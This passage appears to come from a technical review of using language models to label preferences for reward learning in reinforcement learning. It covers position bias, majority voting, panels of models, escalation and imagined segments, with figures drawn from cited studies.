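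Recording a tie is safer when the label won't be used for training. *Dynamic Commonsense Coordination for Empathetic Response Generation* (2026) compares two chatbots on 500 conversations with 1,000 queries, and counts a win only when the same chatbot wins in both orders. Everything else counts as a tie, so contradictory verdicts don't favour either chatbot.

The other approach is to average the two answers. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on a language model's preferences, measured by the probabilities the model assigned to the replies "1" and "2". If the model gives A a probability of 0.9 when A comes first and 0.3 when it comes second, the average is 0.6. The reward model then trains on this probability, called a *soft label*, instead of a definite winner.

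Averaging keeps every pair, which matters when the labeller is weak. In Lee and colleagues' test on summaries, the smallest labelling model chose the same position in both orders for 56% of pairs, and the largest did so for 18%. The double-check would have discarded more than half of the smallest model's labels.

The table below shows how the three treatments affect the pair with totals of 2 and 1 and a predicted probability of 0.73 from the first worked example.

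| Treatment | Target probability | Push on the first total | Push on the second total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discard | None | None | None |
| Tie | 0.5 | Down, 0.23 | Up, 0.23 |
| Average of 0.9 and 0.3 | 0.6 | Down, 0.13 | Up, 0.13 |

The soft label still favours the first segment, but less strongly than the reward model does, so training on it also brings the two segments' total rewards closer together. This change could be a correction or an error, depending on how good the first segment really is.

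Averaging the probabilities from the two orders does not remove position bias completely. Suppose a model without bias would prefer A with a probability of 80%. With the bias that Zhang and colleagues estimated for GPT-4o-mini on summaries, this becomes 56% when A comes first and 93% when it comes second, for an average of 74%. With Claude Haiku's bias, the probabilities are 4% and almost 100%, and the average is 52%, practically a tie. Averaging the log-odds instead recovers the original 80% in both cases, if the bias follows the formula.

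Averaging also requires probabilities. If a labeller names only a winner, two contradictory answers average to one half, which is the same as recording a tie. Having the model write an analysis first can have a similar effect even when probabilities are available, because the analysis often settles the answer before the model gives it, pushing the probabilities close to 0 or 1.

Scores avoid this problem but can hide contradictions. In Li and colleagues' procedure, an answer might score 8 against 7 in one order and 6 against 8 in the other. The averages are 7 and 7.5, so the second answer wins, and the reward model receives a full-strength label even though ChatGPT contradicted itself. For mathematics and multiple-choice questions, Li and colleagues marked a pair as equal when both answers were wrong and gave it no loss, which in practice discards it. They did this because ChatGPT could not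 sensibly rank two wrong answers, a situation similar to comparing two failed attempts by an untrained robot.

Tu and colleagues compared discarding inconsistent answers only with treating them as ties. Their result, which favours discarding, is the best guide available for a labeller that gives a one-word answer after an analysis. Averaging is more promising for a labeller that supplies usable probabilities, but it needs to be tested separately on trajectories.

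### The loss of hard pairs

The check mostly discards pairs on which the labeller is uncertain, and these may be the most useful pairs for training the reward model. A reward model trained only on obvious comparisons might learn that an open drawer is better than a closed one without learning how to score the positions in between.

The effect is smaller than it may seem, because many hard pairs pass by chance. In the earlier example, the labeller is right on 95% of easy pairs and 60% of hard ones, and 80% of the pairs are hard.

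| | Easy pairs | Hard pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Share before the check | 20% | 80% |
| Pairs kept | 91% | 52% |
| Accuracy of kept labels | 99.7% | 69% |
| Share after the check | 30% | 70% |

Hard pairs still make up 70% of the training data and account for nearly all of its wrong labels. Overall accuracy rises from 67% to 78%, partly because the labels are better and partly because the remaining pairs are easier. A fair comparison with another labeller would therefore use the same pairs.

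People are also less consistent on close comparisons. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their judgments of chatbot answers after three days. They preferred the same answer again in 73.9% of the pairs where they had first rated it "much better" and in 58.6% of those where they had rated it "slightly better". The paper then used only the clear preferences to test its models. This makes the test more reliable but leaves out whether a model can predict a slight preference.

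*Hard Cases, Bad Labels* (2026) tested whether training on hard examples still helps when those examples also get the worst labels. It compared classifiers trained on examples they were unsure about with classifiers trained on random examples. On a banknote dataset, choosing hard examples was better on average at every stage, whatever kind of label errors the experiment added. On a breast cancer dataset, with 30% wrong labels concentrated on difficult examples, it was better at only 13 of 20 stages and ended 0.24 percentage points behind, well within the margin of error. Hard examples lost much of their advantage there but did no clear harm. Preference labels from a poor agent can be worse than these, because some of the comparisons have no right answer.

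A better query is enough to improve the labels for some hard pairs. *VARP* (2025) gave a vision-language model a sketch of each trajectory along with its final image. For pairs with nearly identical final images, label accuracy rose from 68% to 84%. If errors were independent, double-checking the original labels would have raised accuracy to 82% but discarded 44% of the pairs.

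## Repeated queries, panels of models and escalation

The double-check discards a pair when the two answers contradict each other. To keep the pair, a researcher can query the model several more times and store the majority answer, a method called *self-consistency*. The extra answers can also come from other language models, or from a stronger model that is given only the difficult pairs.

### The arithmetic of voting

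Suppose a labeller is right with probability p each time and its answers are independent. For an odd number of answers n, the chance that the majority is right is

$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

If each of three answers is independently right with probability p = 0.6, all three are right 21.6% of the time and exactly two are right 43.2% of the time, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time.

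| Accuracy of one answer | Majority of 3 | Majority of 5 | Majority of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% | 26.7% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% | 73.3% |
| 70% | 78.4% | 83.7% | 90.1% |
| 80% | 89.6% | 94.2% | 98.0% |

If a labeller is right less than 50% of the time, voting makes the labels worse. Just above 50%, voting helps slowly, so the least accurate of these labellers gain the least from each extra query. At 60%, five votes give 68% accuracy and the double-check gives 69%. The double-check needs slightly fewer queries per stored label, 3.8 instead of 5, but it loses 48% of the pairs.

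The formula assumes that every pair is equally hard, but real pairs vary in difficulty. The table below shows three hypothetical labellers, each with an average accuracy of 64%, which is close to GPT-4o-mini's on the button task.

| Labeller | One answer | Majority of 5 | Majority of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right 64% of the time on every pair | 64% | 75% | 81% |
| Always right on 28% of pairs, guesses on the rest | 64% | 64% | 64% |
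| Right 90% of the time on 60% of pairs, 25% of the time on the rest | 64% | 64% | 62% |

As the number of votes grows, the majority vote on each pair settles on the answer the labeller gives most often. Accuracy approaches the share of pairs on which that answer is right, plus half the share on which the labeller favours neither answer. For the third labeller this limit is 60%, which is lower than the accuracy of its single answers. Estimating the limit requires several answers to each pair in a reference set, because average accuracy doesn't reveal it.

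### Five votes on one pair or five pairs

Five queries can label one pair by majority vote or five pairs once each. The comparison below uses the earlier measure, in which a label with accuracy p carries a signal of (2p − 1)².

| Accuracy of one answer | Five pairs, one label each | One pair, majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| 70% | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| 80% | 1.80 | 0.78 |

Labelling five pairs gives more signal in every row than voting on one pair. Voting loses some signal because it discards the count, so a 3–2 result and a 5–0 result both become a full-strength label. If the program stores the share of votes instead, one pair with five answers carries as much signal as five pairs with one answer each, as long as the errors are independent. Five pairs still cover more of what the agent does, because all the signal from one pair is about the same two segments.

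Voting makes more sense when pairs are scarce, for example on a physical robot, where each new segment takes time to record. It also makes sense when the reward model is likely to memorise wrong labels.

### Using the share of votes as confidence

In *Navigating Noisy Feedback*, Lin, Shi and colleagues (2024) ask a language model the same question several times and define its confidence in an answer as the fraction of replies that give it. They use this fraction as a soft label, so the cross-entropy loss weights each possible answer by its share of the replies. If c is the share that favours the first of two states, the loss is lowest when the first state's score minus the second's equals ln(c/(1 − c)).

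| Share of replies for the first state | Score gap with the lowest loss |
|---|---|
| 100% | No limit |
| 80% | 1.39 |
| 60% | 0.41 |
| 50% | 0 |

Lin and colleagues prove the result in the last row. With an even split, the loss becomes −½ ln(P(1 − P)), where P is the predicted probability that the first state is preferred. The loss reaches its minimum, ln 2, only when P is one half, which means the two scores are equal.

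They always compare two consecutive states from the same attempt. The agent's reward for a step is the new state's score minus the previous one's, a form of potential-based shaping, so an even split gives the step a reward of zero. If the reward were the score itself, the agent could earn 0.8 per step by going back and forth between two states that both scored 0.8.

The proof considers one pair in isolation, but in a neural network, labels on other pairs also affect the two scores. A model with no preference can also split its replies unevenly. Five coin flips split 3–2 in 62.5% of cases, 4–1 in 31% and 5–0 in 6%, so random answers occasionally look like certainty.

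Lin and colleagues illustrated the effect in a grid world, where an agent walks through rooms to a goal. With perfectly consistent, correct rankings, the scores rose smoothly along the route. When the rankings split evenly on every pair, the scores were the same everywhere. When only one block of squares had even splits, the scores still rose correctly outside it. Inside such a block, the agent gets no guidance, though the reward isn't misleading.

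### Ranking accuracy and the effect of more queries

The grid world came in three versions. NoLock had no doors, Lock had one locked door and its key, and MultiLock had two. Lin and colleagues compared the models' rankings of 1,000 state pairs from each version with a hand-written rule. They then did the same for the score networks trained on single answers from each model.

| | Llama-3 8B | Mixtral | Llama-3 70B | GPT-4 |
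|---|---|---|---|---|
| NoLock, language model | 69% | 76% | 93% | 100% |
| NoLock, score network | 77% | 89% | 98% | 100% |
| Lock, language model | 54% | 65% | 89% | 98% |
| Lock, score network | 55% | 74% | 97% | 98% |
| MultiLock, language model | 58% | 60% | 90% | 99% |
| MultiLock, score network | 66% | 66% | 96% | 99% |

The score networks were often more accurate than the labels they learned from. In NoLock, Mixtral's labels were right 76% of the time, and the network trained on them was right 89% of the time. Similar states appear in many pairs, so training combines many answers even with one query per pair. This supports querying new pairs rather than repeating queries on the same ones.

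With single answers from either of the weaker models, Mixtral and Llama-3 8B, agents failed to learn Lock or MultiLock, whether the reward was the score or the change in score.

To find out how many queries would help, Lin and colleagues made artificial labels for MultiLock. They copied the correct rankings one to ten times and added random errors to each copy, so that each copy stood for one query. Accuracy ranged from 60% to 90%. At 60% accuracy, the agents' average return rose from about 0 with one query to almost optimal with ten. When the labels were more accurate, two queries could be enough for fast learning.

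These errors were independent by design. No pair was harder to label than another, and a mistake on one query didn't make the same mistake more likely on the next, which is the most favourable case for repeated queries. The ten-query agents also learned from ten times as many answers as the single-query agents, so the test doesn't show whether labelling ten times as many pairs once each would have worked as well or better.

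Lin and colleagues ran a harder test with real answers from Mixtral, which they chose because its rankings were the most inconsistent and so had the most to gain. They queried it five times about each pair, with 1,000 to 2,200 pairs in each of four environments. In all four, agents trained on the change in score with five queries learned fastest and reached the highest rewards, averaged over five runs. The improvement was largest in Lock. Some of Mixtral's mistakes must therefore have been random enough to cancel out, although the better method also used five times as many queries.

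Repetition cannot fix an answer that comes from misunderstanding the goal. In Hopper, a task with a simulated one-legged robot, the prompt asked the models to compare the robot's speed in two states, though the goal was for it to move forward without falling. According to Lin and colleagues, the weaker models' answers encouraged it to keep going faster instead. A model that misreads the prompt this way would probably repeat the mistake on every query, and a unanimous vote would turn it into a large reward.

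In a follow-up, Lin, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Speaking the Language of Teamwork*, applied the method to teams of agents. A language model judged each agent's move separately, so that one agent's useful move did not hide another's mistake. The three tasks were:

- **Two-Switch**, in which two agents have to trigger two switches to open a door
- **Victim-Rubble**, in which one agent clears rubble so that the other can reach injured people
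- **Pistonball**, in which five pistons push a ball from right to left

The researchers again made artificial labels by randomly flipping correct ones, this time simulating four queries per pair. Four queries improved learning speed and returns on all three tasks. In Two-Switch, agents failed with single labels that were 70% accurate, but learned some useful policies from four such labels per pair. With four labels that were each 80% accurate, they reached the optimal return.

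They also tried two real queries per pair with a compressed version of Llama 3.1 70B. The second query made learning faster and steadier and raised the return to the optimum, except in Pistonball, where one query had already done so. When the two answers contradict each other, there is no majority, so the pair is kept as a tie. The procedure therefore amounts to a double-check without swapping the order. The results are averages of only three runs.

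### When extra queries did not help

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee and colleagues also tested self-consistency on summaries. Their labeller, Google's PaLM 2 Large, normally wrote one rationale at temperature 0 before giving its probabilities. For self-consistency, they sampled 16 rationales at a higher temperature and averaged the resulting probabilities. They did this with the two summaries in both orders, which took 32 queries per pair.

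| Procedure | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| 1 rationale, temperature 0 | 78.0% |
| 16 rationales, temperature 0.3 | 76.2% |
| 16 rationales, temperature 0.5 | 75.1% |
| 16 rationales, temperature 0.7 | 74.0% |
| 16 rationales, temperature 1.0 | 72.8% |

The comparison changed both the number of rationales and the temperature. A single rationale at temperature 1 might have scored below 72.8%, in which case averaging would have helped. But Lee and colleagues also tried four rationales, and the results were within 0.4 points of those for 16. If a labeller is right 60% of the time and its errors are independent, going from 4 answers to 16 raises accuracy from about 65% to 79%. Here the extra 12 rationales barely improved accuracy, so most of the remaining errors recurred across rationales.

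Lee and colleagues suspect that a higher temperature produces worse rationales. In one of their examples, only the first of two summaries mentions that some adopted kittens have the parasite Giardia. At temperature 0, the model preferred the first summary. At temperature 1, it wrongly attributed this detail to the second summary and preferred that one. Voting is useful only when the sampled answers vary, but on this task the errors introduced by sampling lowered accuracy more than voting raised it.

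In *MAPL*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested repeated queries on a simulated four-legged robot. Three of the researchers, Lin, Shi and Campbell, had also worked on the grid-world study. GPT-5-mini compared the robot's movements several times, and the majority answer became the label. On flat ground, agents trained with one query per comparison learned slightly more slowly at first, but reached nearly the same return as those trained with more, in almost the same number of steps. With three or more queries, the learning curves were almost identical.

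Chen and colleagues conclude that their system tolerates inconsistent answers, but their test is too limited to show that repeated queries are generally unnecessary. It used three runs on the easiest terrain, where the agents may have been close to the best return they could reach, leaving little room for better labels to improve it. Another test measured label accuracy, but it can't isolate the effect of repeated queries because the version that used them also used a separate prompt for each criterion.

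### Why the results differ

The results are consistent if the benefit of repeated queries depends on how many of the labeller's mistakes are random. Mixtral's rankings in the two grid worlds with locks were inconsistent and only 60% to 65% correct, which left many random mistakes to remove. PaLM 2 at temperature 0 already gave close to its most likely answer, so more samples could not add a different opinion. People agree with one another on only 73% to 77% of the same kind of summary comparisons, which left little room for improvement above 78%.

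Lee and colleagues counted correct labels, while Chen and colleagues measured how well the robot walked. This difference matters because more accurate labels don't necessarily produce a better agent. A reward model can average out scattered mistakes without any repeated queries.

A researcher can estimate the benefit of repeated queries before training by collecting nine answers to each of 400 reference pairs, at the temperature planned for the training run. These answers can be used to compare the accuracy of one, three, five and nine votes. If accuracy stops rising at three, further queries should go to new pairs. Splitting the answers as evenly as possible between the two orders of the responses stops position bias from deciding the vote.

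### Consistent answers that stay wrong

*Test-time reinforcement learning*, which has been studied on mathematics questions, trains a model on its own majority answers. The model answers each question many times, and training rewards the responses that match the most common answer, with no correct answer supplied.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate the errors in these labels into two parts. One is sampling variation, when the majority in a particular sample differs from the model's usual answer. The other is a usual answer that is itself wrong. If a question has two possible answers and the model gives the right one with probability ρ, the chance that the majority of m samples differs from its usual answer is at most

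$$e^{-2m(\rho - 1/2)^2}$$

For ρ = 0.7, this is about 8% with 31 samples and 0.6% with 63. The formula gives the same values for ρ = 0.3, but the usual answer is then wrong, so a vote over 63 samples produces the wrong label at least 99.4% of the time. More votes make the label more stable in both cases, and you can't tell from the votes alone which case applies.

Wang and colleagues tested several training methods on five language models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and six sets of mathematics and science questions. Training on plain majority votes over 32 samples raised accuracy in 23 of the 30 combinations of model and question set, lowered it in four, and collapsed in the other three. On MMLU-Pro's mathematics questions, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 improved from 72.4% to 76.1%, while the 1.5-billion-parameter version fell from 39.5% to 10.9%.

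During training, all 32 sampled answers to some questions became identical. A majority vote can't add anything in that case, and the shared answer may still be wrong. The model also lost the correct answer to some questions that the majority had originally answered correctly. Wang and colleagues attribute this loss to repeated reinforcement of wrong majority answers.

Training a judge on its own verdicts carries a similar risk. In *ConsistRM*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained two small Qwen3 models to compare chatbot answers, using each model's own majority verdict as the label. Average accuracy over five benchmarks rose by 0.9 points for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.8 points for the 8-billion-parameter model. But on one of them, RMB, the larger model's accuracy fell from 78.8% to 74.2%.

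Liang and colleagues' system also takes earlier labels into account. It averages the current verdicts, counting −1 for the first answer and +1 for the second, and adds the average of the labels from earlier rounds. If the current average is −0.2 and the past average is 0.5, the sum is 0.3, so the second answer is preferred. If the two averages cancel, the pair gets no label. This method beat plain majority voting by 0.8 points for the smaller model and 0.5 for the larger. Adding a reward for explanations that resembled one another brought the total gain over the untrained models to 2.4 and 2.6 points. Using earlier labels makes the new ones more stable, but the system has no outside source of correct answers, so a mistake present from the beginning can persist.

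In most systems that train robots, the labeller doesn't change. Its repeated mistakes still enter the reward model, and the agent then learns to reach the states that get too much reward as a result.

### Panels of different models

If one model repeats its mistakes, another might make different ones. *PrefCLM* (2025), which Chen and colleagues cite among earlier work on robot manipulation, applies this idea to trajectories with a "crowd" of language models. Such a crowd adds less the more often its members are wrong about the same pairs.

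*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured this with nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. In the main test, the models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The reference answer for each pair was the majority opinion of 100 people.

Kohli recorded which questions each model got wrong and calculated the correlation between the errors of each pair of models. A correlation of 0 means that one model's errors don't help predict the other's, and 1 means that both are wrong on exactly the same questions. The average was 0.391. Since the models were wrong on about 32% of the questions, this implies that when one model was wrong, another was also wrong about 59% of the time.

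The correlation determines how many independent votes a panel is worth. If each of n votes has variance v and every two have correlation r, the variance of their average is

$$\frac{v}{n}\big(1 + (n-1)r\big)$$

For independent votes it would be v divided by their number. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

With nine judges and r = 0.391, this is 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9/4.128, or 2.18.

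| Judges | Effective votes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.68 |
| 5 | 1.95 |
| 9 | 2.18 |
| 100 | 2.52 |

A panel of any size whose judges have this correlation is never worth more than 1/0.391, or about 2.56, independent votes. The fifth to ninth judges together add less than the second.

Kohli repeated the test on two other sets of language questions and on RewardBench, where the judges choose the better of two chatbot answers. The last column below shows the panel's estimated accuracy if its members had made their errors independently.

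| Task | Panel of nine | Best single judge | Panel with independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (the main test) | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

RewardBench is the closest of the four to preference labelling. On it, the nine judges' votes were equivalent to 1.99 independent votes, and the best single judge was 2.8 points more accurate than the panel.

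Voting was still better than picking a judge at random. On the main test, the average judge was right 67.5% of the time, 4.5 percentage points less often than the panel. Without a reference set, a researcher can't find out which judge is best, so a panel offers some protection against picking a poor one.

More elaborate ways of combining the votes barely helped. Weighting each judge by its measured accuracy raised the panel's accuracy from 72.0% to 72.2% on the main test and made no difference on RewardBench. Asking for reasoning first raised the correlation to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2% on the main test.

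Choosing models from different companies did not solve the problem either. The most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a correlation of 0.603. A panel of the most accurate judge from each developer was worth 1.93 votes, because the best models tended to fail on the same difficult questions.

Some of the correlation could come from questions on which people disagree, where every judge who sides with the minority counts as wrong. Kohli looked separately at the 179 questions on which at least 80% of people agreed. The panel was worth 2.67 votes there, better but still far from nine. Ten human labels on the three sets of language questions were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes, although that estimate treats all the annotators as interchangeable.

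These correlations were measured on text, and may differ for panels that judge trajectories. On the button task, the errors in GPT-4o-mini's two answers had a correlation of about 0.2, lower than for most pairs of Kohli's judges. A labeller that often guesses has less correlated errors because many of them are random, which is also why repeated queries helped Mixtral. The low correlation therefore doesn't show that asking one model repeatedly is better in general than asking a panel of different models.

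Panels may do better when their members receive different information. For example, PRIMT combines a model given images with one given coordinates, which include the gripper's position even when it is hidden from the camera. Measuring the correlation between the two models' errors on the same reference pairs would show whether the second model is worth its cost.

### Passing uncertain pairs to a stronger labeller

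A panel makes the same number of queries for every pair. *Escalation* uses a cheap labeller for most pairs and sends only the uncertain ones to a person or a stronger model.

A program could use the double-check to choose which pairs to send to a stronger model. On the button task, GPT-4o-mini gave consistent, correct labels to 45.8% of pairs and consistent, wrong labels to 17.5%. RL-SaLLM-F discarded the other 36.7%, but the program could instead send those pairs to the stronger model and store its answers.

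| Stronger model's accuracy on the escalated pairs | Accuracy of all labels |
|---|---|
| 50% | 64% |
| 75% | 73% |
| 95% | 81% |

Discarding the difficult pairs gave an accuracy of 72.3%. To match that while keeping every pair, a stronger model would have to label about 72% of the difficult pairs correctly. Its accuracy on easy pairs doesn't matter, because it is never given them. Even a perfect stronger model could not raise overall accuracy above 82.5%, because it would not be given the pairs that were consistently mislabeled.

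GPT-4o cost 20 times as much per query as GPT-4o-mini. At that ratio, querying the cheaper model twice per pair and escalating 36.7% of pairs to the stronger model costs about 47% as much as querying the stronger model once for every pair.

Disagreement within a panel could also trigger escalation. In Kohli's main test, the majority was right on 90.9% of the questions on which the judges all agreed and 63.1% of the rest. Disagreement was a useful warning, but it occurred on 681 of the 1,000 questions, so most questions would still be escalated. Unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if the judges had been independent.

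*Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* describes ROVED, a system that starts with a labeller that needs much less computation. An embedding model similar to CLIP scores how well each frame of a segment matches a description of the task, such as "open the door". ROVED adds up the scores for each segment and labels the one with the higher total as preferred. This is fast because the model doesn't write an analysis, but the labels are often wrong.

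To decide which labels to trust, ROVED compares them with the reward model's predictions. For a label that names a winner, its measure of disagreement equals the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gives to that winner. The program then uses two thresholds:

- If the disagreement is below the lower threshold, it keeps the label.
- If the disagreement is above the upper threshold, it assumes that the label is wrong and reverses it.
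- If the disagreement is between the two, the pair is uncertain and may go to the stronger labeller, as far as the budget allows.

With thresholds of 1 and 3, for example, the program would keep a label if the reward model gave it a probability above 37% and reverse it if the probability was below 5%. In practice, the lower threshold changes during training. It includes an allowance for uncertainty that shrinks over time, so the program accepts doubtful labels more readily at the beginning than later.

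The method relies on a finding that neural networks tend to learn correct labels before they memorise wrong ones. It works best when the mistakes are scattered. If the embedding model ranks states backwards, as CLIP did with the drawer, the reward model can learn the same ranking. The two models then agree, so the program does not escalate the comparison. The program might also reverse a correct label.

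ROVED also uses the stronger labeller's answers to improve the weaker one. It leaves the embedding model unchanged but trains two small layers on top of it, one for images and one for text. The layers learn from the escalated pairs and from predicting which action the robot took between two consecutive frames. A correction to one pair can therefore change the labels on similar pairs, including some that ROVED would not have escalated.

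On robot tasks from MetaWorld, ROVED matched or exceeded PEBBLE's performance with 50% to 80% fewer labels from the stronger source. Reusing the adapted embedding model on related tasks increased the cumulative reduction to between 75% and 90%.

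## Changing the comparison: separate criteria, clearer pairs and ratings

When a comparison has no clear winner, more queries or a stronger labeller cannot settle it, so researchers have tried changing the comparison itself. They have split one question into several, paired a real segment with an imagined one that is better, looked for pairs that are easier to tell apart, and replaced comparisons with ratings.

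### Asking about each criterion separately

The four-legged robot in MAPL has to run at a commanded speed, stay level and avoid stumbling. One segment may be faster and another steadier, and a model that gives a single verdict has to decide which matters more. Chen and colleagues instead have GPT-5-mini compare the segments on one criterion at a time:

- velocity tracking, or how closely the robot's speed matches the command
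- stability, or how well the body keeps its height and avoids tilting
- smoothness, or how gradually the control signals change and how rarely the robot stumbles

Each pair gets three labels, which may favour different segments. The reward model is a single network with three outputs, and each output learns from the labels for one criterion. A program then multiplies the three scores by weights and adds them up:

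$$S = w_{\text{vel}}S_{\text{vel}} + w_{\text{sta}}S_{\text{sta}} + w_{\text{smo}}S_{\text{smo}}$$

The agent's reward at each step is the change in S since the previous step. This reward could also resolve the conflict in the button-pressing pair, where one hand was closer to the target and the other was approaching it. If the score measures closeness, the agent earns reward by approaching the target, so the direction of movement needs no separate criterion.

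Chen and colleagues set the weights by hand, using 1.5 for velocity, 1.0 for stability and 0.1 for smoothness on flat ground and hills. On stairs and obstacles, they raised the smoothness weight to 0.25 to discourage stumbling. Suppose one state scores 0.4 higher than another on velocity but 0.5 lower on stability, with equal smoothness. With weights of 1.5 and 1.0, the faster state is ahead by 0.1. With equal weights of 1.0, the steadier state is ahead by 0.1. GPT-5-mini's labels are the same in both cases, so whoever sets the weights decides the trade-off between velocity and stability.

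The exact weights for velocity and stability mattered little as long as they were large, but a high weight on smoothness lowered the robot's performance. Chen and colleagues could measure this because they had an expert's reward formula for the task. On a new task, somebody would have to watch the robot and adjust the weights by eye. A weighted sum also lets enough speed make up for any amount of wobbling, which the designer may not want.

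One test compared the accuracy of four ways of asking a language model for preferences on 100 pairs of trajectories. LAPP, an earlier system, uses a carefully designed prompt that produces one overall label.

| Method | Overall | Velocity | Stability | Smoothness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt, one overall label | 63% | – | – | – |
| LAPP | 68% | – | – | – |
| One prompt, three labels | – | 67% | 67% | 98% |
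| Three prompts, several queries each (MAPL) | – | 88% | 76% | 98% |

The first column uses the expert's full reward as its reference, while the others use only the part of that reward for one criterion, so the 63% and the 88% measure different things. A fairer test would combine MAPL's three labels into one winner and compare it with the full reward. The last two rows use the same references, but MAPL differs from the row above it in both separate prompts and repeated queries. The gain on velocity is too large to be chance, but the gain on stability could be.

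The trained agents' performance is stronger evidence. On all four terrains, MAPL's agents did at least as well as agents trained on the expert's reward, and on some they did better. Agents trained on LAPP's labels did not learn useful behaviour. LAPP normally adds its learned reward to a hand-written one, which Chen and colleagues left out to make the comparison fair. MAPL also did much worse when they used the score itself as the reward instead of the change in score. But LAPP still failed when its reward was the change in score, which suggests that the separate criteria mattered too.

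All three criteria were necessary. Agents trained only on velocity barely moved forward, and adding stability did not help. Agents trained on all three achieved nearly twice the return of those trained on the best pair. Smoothness was essential even though it had the smallest weight, 0.1, so the weights don't directly measure how important each criterion is. This may be because consistent labels push a reward model's scores further apart. The smoothness score may therefore vary more than the others and need a smaller weight to have the same influence.

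### Several objectives, one label

A model can also consider each criterion separately but give a single overall label. *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control* (Zhao, Cahill and Dusparic, 2026) describes training an agent to operate the traffic lights at a simulated four-way junction. GPT-4.1-nano received a list of objectives and an overall goal, such as cutting emissions with little or no loss of traffic flow. It described how well each segment met each objective, then compared the two segments and gave one label, using the wording of the goal to weigh the objectives against each other.

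For comparison, Zhao and colleagues trained agents on nine different weighted sums of the measured traffic flow and emissions, and kept the best. The agent trained on GPT-4.1-nano's labels let through about as many vehicles as the best weighted-sum agent, but the traffic emitted about 65 grams of carbon dioxide per second instead of 60. The agent trained on GPT-4.1-nano's labels did better than agents trained on traffic flow or emissions alone.

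A second experiment tested how well the prompt's wording could control the trade-off. Demand was the same in both directions, and a request for balance produced nearly equal flows. A prompt to prioritize north–south traffic because of buses raised its share to 58%, and a prompt to ensure high north–south flow because of possible emergency vehicles raised it to 77%.

The wording clearly had an effect, but nobody could have predicted those percentages from it. To get a share of 65%, a researcher would have to guess at a new wording, collect new labels and train again. With MAPL's separate scores, a researcher can change the weights and reuse the labels. Changing the wording is easier for someone who knows what they want but cannot express it as numbers.

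GPT-4.1-nano chose neither option in 44% of comparisons, and the program discarded those pairs. Conflicting objectives may explain some of these cases. Zhao and colleagues did not test a prompt without the separate analyses, so the experiment does not show how much the analyses helped.

### Adding an imagined segment

Separate criteria do not help when two segments are almost equally bad by every criterion. RL-SaLLM-F therefore adds a third segment. Once a pair has passed the double-check, GPT-4o-mini writes a better version of the segment it preferred, starting from the same initial state. The prompt for the button task calls for the hand to move smoothly to the object and then push it to the target. A program checks that the reply has the right format and number of steps, then stores the imagined and real segments as a new pair, with the imagined one labeled as better.

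The button-pressing pair shows why this can help. GPT-4o-mini preferred the hand farther from the target, so the label raised the scores of distant states. Suppose it then generates an imagined segment that starts at the same place and reaches the button. The new pair lowers the scores of the distant states and raises the scores of states near the button, which counteracts the doubtful label. This works even if GPT-4o-mini preferred the worse of the two real segments, as long as the imagined one is better than both. The imagined segment also gives the reward model an example of success before the agent has succeeded.

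The imagined movement does not have to be physically possible, because the policy never copies it and the reward model only learns from it which states are good. Tu and colleagues assume that the reward is *Markovian*, meaning that it depends only on the current state. If a pressed button is good no matter how the hand got there, an impossible route to it does no harm. The assumption fails for tasks like the clockwise ring, where only the movement matters.

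Each state includes the previous positions, so impossible jumps still appear in the input to RL-SaLLM-F's reward model. The model could therefore learn to reward speeds that the arm cannot reach. Tu and colleagues found the imagined segments useful anyway.

Tu and colleagues scored the imagined segments with the task's hidden reward. On average, these segments scored higher than the real ones GPT-4o-mini had preferred, and at least as high as the real ones a scripted teacher would have preferred. The imagined segments were especially good for pressing the button and opening the drawer, where RL-SaLLM-F also outperformed PEBBLE. When the researchers generated segments with a network trained on 30 expert demonstrations instead of the language model, the segments often worked less well.

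Agents did much worse without the imagined segments, but when Tu and colleagues trained the reward model on imagined pairs alone, the agents improved quickly at first and often became unstable later. One possible reason is that late in training, many real segments are already successful. If a real segment shows a button fully pressed, an imagined segment cannot improve on it, but the program still labels the imagined one as the winner. Labels on pairs of real segments would limit the effect of these errors.

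Tu and colleagues also tested the finished reward models on a public dataset recorded from an agent that succeeded about half the time. The table shows how often each reward model ranked a pair of recorded segments correctly.

| Task | With imagined segments | Without | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing the button | 77.3% | 66.7% | 11 |
| Opening the drawer | 71.1% | 64.0% | 7 |
| Opening the door | 74.5% | 69.9% | 5 |
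| Reported average | 74.5% | 66.9% | 8 |

The three figures in the first column actually average 74.3%, but the difference is trivial. This test is fairer than comparing label accuracy during training, because both reward models score the same data. The improvement could come directly from the imagined pairs or from the successful attempts that the better agent later produced. Tu and colleagues credit the wider coverage of successful behaviour.

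The main risk is that the system assumes the label on an imagined pair is correct and never compares the imagined segment with the real one. If GPT-4o-mini misunderstands which way the button moves, it can repeat the mistake in every segment it writes, and the double-check won't catch it because it covers only the real pairs. Each checked pair can add one imagined pair, so up to half of the training data depends on this assumption. Many segments can also be bad even when the average score is high. The segments are lists of coordinates, so a program could at least confirm that the object ends up near the target before storing the pair.

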